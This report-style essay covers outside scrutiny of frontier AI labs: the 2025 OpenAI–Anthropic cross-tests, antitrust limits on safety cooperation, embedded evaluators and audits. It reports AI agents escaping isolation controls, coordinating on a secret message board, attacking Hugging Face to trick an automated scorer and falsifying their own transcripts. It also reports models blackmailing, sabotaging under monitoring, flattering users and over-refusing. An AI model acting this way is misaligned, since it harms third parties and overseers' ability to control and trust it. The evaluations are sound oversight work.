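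The restricted release is weaker evidence. It fits a sincere fear of misuse, but scarcity can also make a product more desirable, and the partners were valuable customers. Later events showed that a reputation for dangerous models can hurt a company. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both models for every customer. Access returned on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic may not have foreseen this in April, so the suspension reveals little about its motives then.

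On this evidence, Anthropic's warning about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities was largely accurate, but it probably overstated how much better the model was than older ones at finding them. Researchers could test this by giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same unexamined code and the same budget, then counting the real flaws each one found.

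## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A rival developer has the skill to check a company's claims about its models and has no incentive to overlook faults. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind.

### How the exercise worked

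Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

All of these models were already on sale, and the testers used them through the public interface for software developers. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters on this interface that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship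 reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's tools.

Each company chose its own tests and published its own report, so each decided what to tell the public about its rival. They exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

### What each company found

OpenAI (2025) reported results in four areas:

- Conflicting instructions: the Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. On one test of keeping a password secret, both got a perfect score, as did o3.
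- Jailbreaks: OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini.
- False answers: without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more false statements.
- Scheming: 13 simulated situations tempted a model to lie, break a promise or sabotage its work. OpenAI ran each one 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

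Anthropic focused on how models behave in long conversations. An automated auditor, built from a version of Claude, played users in thousands of invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. In most cases a simple, direct request was enough. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, sometimes including encouragement of apparent delusions.

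In a separate fictional scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models, so their rates are not directly comparable with other models' rates.

The two reports give opposite impressions of whose models refuse too much. OpenAI wrote that Claude's refusals made it less useful, while Bowman and colleagues found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% of conversations compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both can be right, because OpenAI asked difficult factual questions that a model might get wrong, while Anthropic looked for harmless requests that a model mistook for dangerous ones.

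OpenAI also stressed that GPT-5, released after the tests, had improved on several of the faults that Anthropic found. Anthropic made a similar claim about its newer Claude Opus 4.1. Each company had tested its own model, so neither claim had the outside check that the exercise was meant to provide.

### Whether the rivals were fair to each other

The reports show little sign that either company favored its own models, though each had a reason to. Anthropic rated o3 as highly as its own models. OpenAI's staff checked many of the jailbreak results by hand and concluded that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage came from errors by the automated grader, which they could have left in to make Claude look worse.

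Unintended bias was a larger problem. Developers design tests around the models they know, which can make their own models look worse. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming tests by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenario around Claude's known weaknesses.

Anthropic's software had the opposite effect. It was built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of conversations. In a test of whether models could secretly carry out a harmful task while being monitored, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well the models could work with Anthropic's setup, not to any particular skill at sabotage.

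The results also depended on the method. When Anthropic used a second automated auditor, which investigated each model 50 times, o3 no longer resisted misuse better than the Claude models. The exercise was therefore more useful for finding faults than for ranking the companies, and both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

### What the design left out

The tests could not affect the decision to release any of these models, because customers were already using them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers this a possible shortcoming and argues for deeper cooperation. The companies also studied what models might try to do, but did not estimate how likely serious harm was in practice. Because they relaxed some filters, they learned little about each other's complete protections, which competitors can rarely see.

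The tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model never schemes in 100 runs of a test, it could still scheme in up to 3% of runs in that situation over the long term. This would be a serious risk in a model that handles millions of tasks.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill, since either company could have refused to relax its filters or withdrawn access. In early August 2025, after the tests but before the companies published their results, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken Claude's terms of service, which forbid customers to use it to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, but this left it to decide which uses counted as safety testing.

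The effort required is another obstacle. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people, and Anthropic released several of its own. Anyone can run published tests without the other developer's cooperation, although developers can also train their models on them.

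### Cooperation since the exercise

By September 2026, cooperation had widened to include Google. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He did not describe another round of cross-testing in the quoted remarks, so they are weak evidence that the companies repeated the 2025 exercise.

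The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that warned of "risk creep", gives companies a more permanent way to cooperate. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members share information with each other. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that discovers a dangerous fault warns its competitors in time, or how much it tells them.

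### When safety cooperation could count as collusion

Antitrust law may discourage deeper cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, applies only if companies have made an agreement. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

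Felstead describes how safety cooperation could fall into each of the forbidden categories. Two companies might set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, or agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. They might also agree to delay new models, which a court could see as restricting output. Even without such an agreement, exchanging release dates or pricing plans during safety work could make it easier for companies to collude.

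Joint testing and sharing accident reports are less likely to cause serious legal trouble. However, Felstead notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer commercially sensitive information from it. Testing models before release would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise but add some legal risk. An independent go-between could reduce this risk by passing on only the safety findings.

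Pauses are the hardest case. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop certain work after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause after a failed test | Considerable, because a court could find it illegal per se |
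| Shared auditor | Each company contracts with the same auditor and pauses if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent, objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | The law requires companies to pause | None |

A promise by one company can also turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent. Felstead thinks acting on the promise could raise antitrust problems.

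Race models such as Gan's predict that safety improves most when companies agree to limit their speed together, but these agreements are also the most likely to break the law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, places the legal boundary between companies that slow down together and companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables.

### How large the legal risk is

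Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but that the uncertainty alone may deter companies. An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. State attorneys general, competitors and customers can sue, as well as federal agencies.

Some current and former officials see antitrust law as less of an obstacle. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies need no exemption for genuine safety work because the law does not prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who led the division in September 2026, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law allows more safety coordination than the public debate suggests.

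The companies have taken different positions. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, and in September 2026 Amodei called for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver. The two may have had different activities in mind, since talking about safety is legally much easier than slowing down together. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

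Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow AI progress. The case does not show that they broke the law, but it gives other companies a reason to be careful about what they say to competitors.

### Exemptions and official guidance

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some joint research. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover jointly designed safety tests but not pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. He suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to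 review.

Another precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. Like the 2015 act, the draft covers sharing information and assistance, so it would not clearly protect a joint slowdown in AI development.

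Agencies can act faster than Congress. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also included "safety zones" for arrangements they presumed lawful, such as those between companies with at most 20% of a market. That safety zone probably would not have covered the leading AI developers, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

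A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department may decline to answer, and it can change its position later. In September 2026 it was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Such guidance could influence courts but would not stop private parties from suing.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One of them doubted that agencies could weigh lost competition against greater safety, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe work, and the court rejected that defense. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, developers would have to show that a slowdown helps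 competition, not just that it prevents a disaster.

### Safety as cover for a cartel

Critics of an antitrust exemption fear that the leading companies would use it to protect their position. If they agreed to slow down, they could spend less on computing power without losing customers to one another. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, warned that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar concerns in Washington. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

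Ferguson and Gomez may be right about the commercial benefit even if the companies sincerely fear a catastrophe. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Smaller developers would be hurt most if the leading companies chose tests that no one else could afford to run.

Close cooperation could also make the risk analysis less reliable. Two companies that regularly test each other might soften their reports to avoid harsh ones in return. The 2025 reports show no sign of this, but they cover only one round of testing. Companies could lower the risk by publishing their test materials and letting outsiders repeat the tests, neither of which would require an antitrust exemption. A law requiring a joint slowdown would remove the antitrust problem and take the final decision away from the companies, although they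 could still lobby for rules that suit them.

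## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An outside evaluator that sells no AI models avoids most of the legal and commercial problems competitors face when testing each other's models, but it sees only what the developer allows. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two nonprofits into its premises to examine records of a serious incident. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to give outside evaluators longer-lasting access.

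### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

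METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, for a narrow investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried it out and set out its terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

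The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later.

Several important subjects were outside the investigation's scope:

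- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

OpenAI's reasons for the dates were that the agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal services on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. These dates make sense for a study of the attack alone, but they exclude the following week, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

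Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed publicly, and OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The investigators could therefore ask whether a test designed by outsiders had helped cause the behaviour, but not whether OpenAI's training had.

### How much of the evidence the investigators saw

METR and OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in all. Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had secretly set up.

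| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 280 | unclear |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | about 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | just over 90% |

OpenAI had selected the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how complete they were, METR randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, got a similar result and assembled a much larger set of transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

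The extra access changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier automated search had missed. If the investigators had published after the first visit, they would have had to say that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming and correcting a weakness in its own data. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of records. They also could not run new experiments on the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

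There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, mainly ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed the risks of this in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One of them quoted a footnote in which METR described an analysis agent that had failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that this was deliberate. Still, investigators who use a developer's model to examine that developer's incident depend on the developer for both their tools and their evidence.

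### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

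OpenAI described this motive too, so the accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. But the emphasis affects what a reader thinks should be done. If agents attack only to get answers, a developer can respond by hiding the answers better. The problem is harder if agents already have the answers and keep attacking to deceive whatever checks their work.

METR also supplied the best-known figures on the scale of the incident. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

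OpenAI's account covers more ground, including some embarrassing facts. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also reported that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI would probably have left these facts out if it had wanted to hide its mistakes.

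Other claims are favourable to OpenAI. The company said that its current monitoring system, if it had been running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Both claims are important for judging whether a similar attack could happen again, but METR had no mandate to check them. OpenAI said that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped to validate its understanding of the incident. An update by OpenAI (2026) described CrowdStrike's work as checking what the models had done on OpenAI's networks and those of other organisations.

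### What OpenAI could remove

METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed some figures and details about methods to protect its intellectual property.

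METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The statement is useful because the people who made it had read the removed material, but it does not cover subjects that were out of scope from the start.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI based it partly on METR's work.

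METR wrote that its work relies on good relations with companies and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

One commenter on LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Others replied that the report was much better than an account from OpenAI alone.

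Both points are reasonable. Because OpenAI controlled publication, the report is weak evidence that nothing worse happened. But that control casts little doubt on the report's unflattering findings, which OpenAI had no commercial reason to want published. The terms also let the investigators give their opinions afterwards. One of them wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

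### The promises of September 2026

Six days of access after an incident is very different from continuous access. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the agents' message board in May, when OpenAI's team noticed it. The evaluator might have missed its importance, as OpenAI's leaders did, but would have had several weeks to ask about it.

On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. Later that month Anthropic announced a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this as the first embedded partnership in the field and reports that the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's.

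CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which planned to try out parts of the arrangement with their own money. OpenAI was less far along. In a 9 October statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

The White House accord extended a weaker form of the idea to more companies. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the one-page document at the end of September. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

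CNBC noted that nobody had settled who should pay the evaluators, how much they should see or whom they should report to. A developer could therefore hire a firm for a short review of its written procedures and say it had kept the promise. It would get as much credit under the accord as a developer that gave evaluators a desk, a login and the right to publish.

Competition makes the narrow version more attractive. Members of Congress and OpenAI's rivals and customers could all read in METR's report how hundreds of the company's agents had cooperated in a crime-like attack. A developer that investigates its own incidents can leave such details out. Common terms for admitting evaluators would remove this advantage, but the companies have no such terms.

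A shared evaluator could also help with coordination. If METR worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could apply the same methods to both and notice when they used the same term differently. It could also warn one developer about a type of failure it had seen at the other, if its contracts allowed this. Both developers would have to trust it with secrets they want to keep from each other.

### Time before a release

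Most outside evaluators never enter a developer's offices, and the developer decides how long they can test a new model before its release.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, narrowed its assessment to fit and then received only four days. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

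Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

An evaluator that refuses poor terms loses the work, and the developer may find another that accepts them, so evaluators have a collective action problem too. AEF-1 partly addresses this by asking them to disclose the conditions of each evaluation and any conflicts of interest. Using the standard did not get SecureBio more time, but readers can see how little it had and give its results less weight.

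### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. It is funded mainly by donations and also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with the $13.6 million in contributions it received in all of 2024.

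The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, which organises large charitable gifts (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). This was more than the total contributions METR recorded for that year. The increase is still large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

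METR accepts free use of the companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth during the six days at OpenAI, or about 3% of its 2024 contributions. Credits are a weaker temptation than cash because an evaluator cannot spend them on salaries or rent. Still, METR acknowledges that free use and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Its donors protect it from losing income after a harsh report, but they cannot replace lost access.

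Donations may also bias evaluators towards alarm. People who fund research on loss of control probably think the danger is real, and an evaluator might want to justify the donors' concern. The Hugging Face investigation shows little sign of this bias. METR reported that when the agents reasoned about tampering with transcripts, in the cases it saw, they always aimed to fool an automated scorer, never people. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals, and called this really good news.

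Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for the work. It said it did so because the work was urgent and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is very large, so it could probably survive losing one client more easily than a small evaluator could. But another part of Accenture helps Anthropic promote the use of its AI tools in business. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, found a serious fault in Claude, the finding would make it harder to sell a product that Accenture helps promote. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press releases.

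Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem goes beyond who pays for a particular report, because an auditor also has to consider whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business. Pooled funding would help if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. Otherwise, evaluators would still compete to be acceptable to the companies they judge.

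### A small profession

Evaluators also have personal ties to developers. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

Such ties are hard to avoid. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule against evaluators with friends or former colleagues at a frontier developer might exclude most of the people who could understand the transcripts.

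Future jobs are a subtler influence. A young evaluator who writes a harsh report about OpenAI may be judging a possible employer, and few others in the field have as much money. NPR and CNBC give no example of anyone who softened a finding for this reason. Such a case would be almost impossible to prove, because nobody can compare the published report with the one the evaluator would otherwise have written. Some professions make auditors wait before they join a company they have audited. A waiting period might work here too, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career, and the field already has too few people.

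### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

A developer's employees who help outside evaluators have more to lose. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown in AI development, according to a letter the three published on 8 October.

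OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes the company as saying that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

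The researchers gave separate accounts:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details and only in conversation, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.
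- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. It also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

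### What is not established

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their statements suggest. Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI had brought up their contact with outsiders. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The two sides dispute whether the three shared anything they should not have, and whether this was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them.

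By 9 October OpenAI had not said publicly what information was involved, who had received it or which rules forbade sharing it. It also had not shown that it treats other employees the same way for the same conduct. METR declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell whether METR had received anything improper. The three researchers had said what they believed OpenAI's motive was but had given no direct evidence of it.

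The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI dismissed prominent advocates of outside oversight within weeks of promising more of it. However, employees who talk to outside evaluators every day also have the most opportunities to break confidentiality rules, even by accident, so a company that enforced those rules honestly would probably catch them more often than others. Wang's case is not simply about METR under either explanation, since the stated reason involved an executive's inbox.

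The blog thezvi is sceptical of OpenAI but acknowledges that the company may have good legal reasons for its silence. Employers often cannot discuss individual staff in public. An outside lawyer or arbitrator could read the evidence confidentially and publish a conclusion, and other employees would learn more from that than from competing posts on social media.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute. But employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

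METR's investigation depended on employees who were willing to help. The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put together its sets of transcripts. If the researchers had been less willing, METR might have taken much longer to discover that the second set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An embedded evaluator would rely less on goodwill if its contract let it search the developer's records directly and talk to staff without a manager present, and protected employees who answered its questions.

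## Audits required by law, and who pays the auditor

An embedded evaluator can see only what its contract allows, and a developer can refuse to sign a contract. A law can require every large developer to open its records to an outside auditor, so that less careful companies cannot gain an advantage by refusing. Illinois passed the first such law in the United States in July 2026. Under that law, each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement that has led to false reports in other industries.

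### How an audit differs from an evaluation

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. An auditor may run evaluations, but also checks whether the developer ran the tests reported in its system card, followed its own rules for releasing the model, and tested the same model that customers use.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage also co-wrote the 2019 paper on responsible development. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry out or sell audits, so they may benefit if demand for them grows.

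Their plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It treats the whole company as the subject of the audit, because a favourable report on one model can mislead readers in several ways:

- The auditor examines the public model while a riskier one runs inside the company.
- The developer changes the system after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or adding a tool.
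- A model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but contributes to harm when other software links many of its actions together.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not, and a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards.

The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products could easily have missed the danger.

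### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The dates in the table are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, statements by staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
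| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data, and safety-related decisions and messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

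At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would still take the company's word for most other things. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. This can reveal carelessness or cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide an entire training run.

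A level 3 auditor would look for hidden training by accounting for the company's computing power. A level 4 audit should work even against a company that tries hard to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on large investments in the necessary technology beginning soon.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why the difference matters, because an auditor who had trusted the company's selection of transcripts would not have noticed how much was missing.

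Even a thorough audit soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's approval to lapse when the developer makes an important change. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring software settings continuously. A yearly audit alone would be too infrequent, because the leading developers replace their models much more often.

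### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In early 2001 Enron complained about an Andersen partner who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen removed him from the work. Enron went bankrupt that December, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

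Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should not depend on a few large clients. Rules in other fields treat a client as a possible threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Enron was far below these limits, providing less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the partners and the office that handled the account had much more to lose than the firm as a whole, so the pressure fell on them. Accenture's size therefore only partly protects against bias when its subsidiary Faculty assesses Anthropic.

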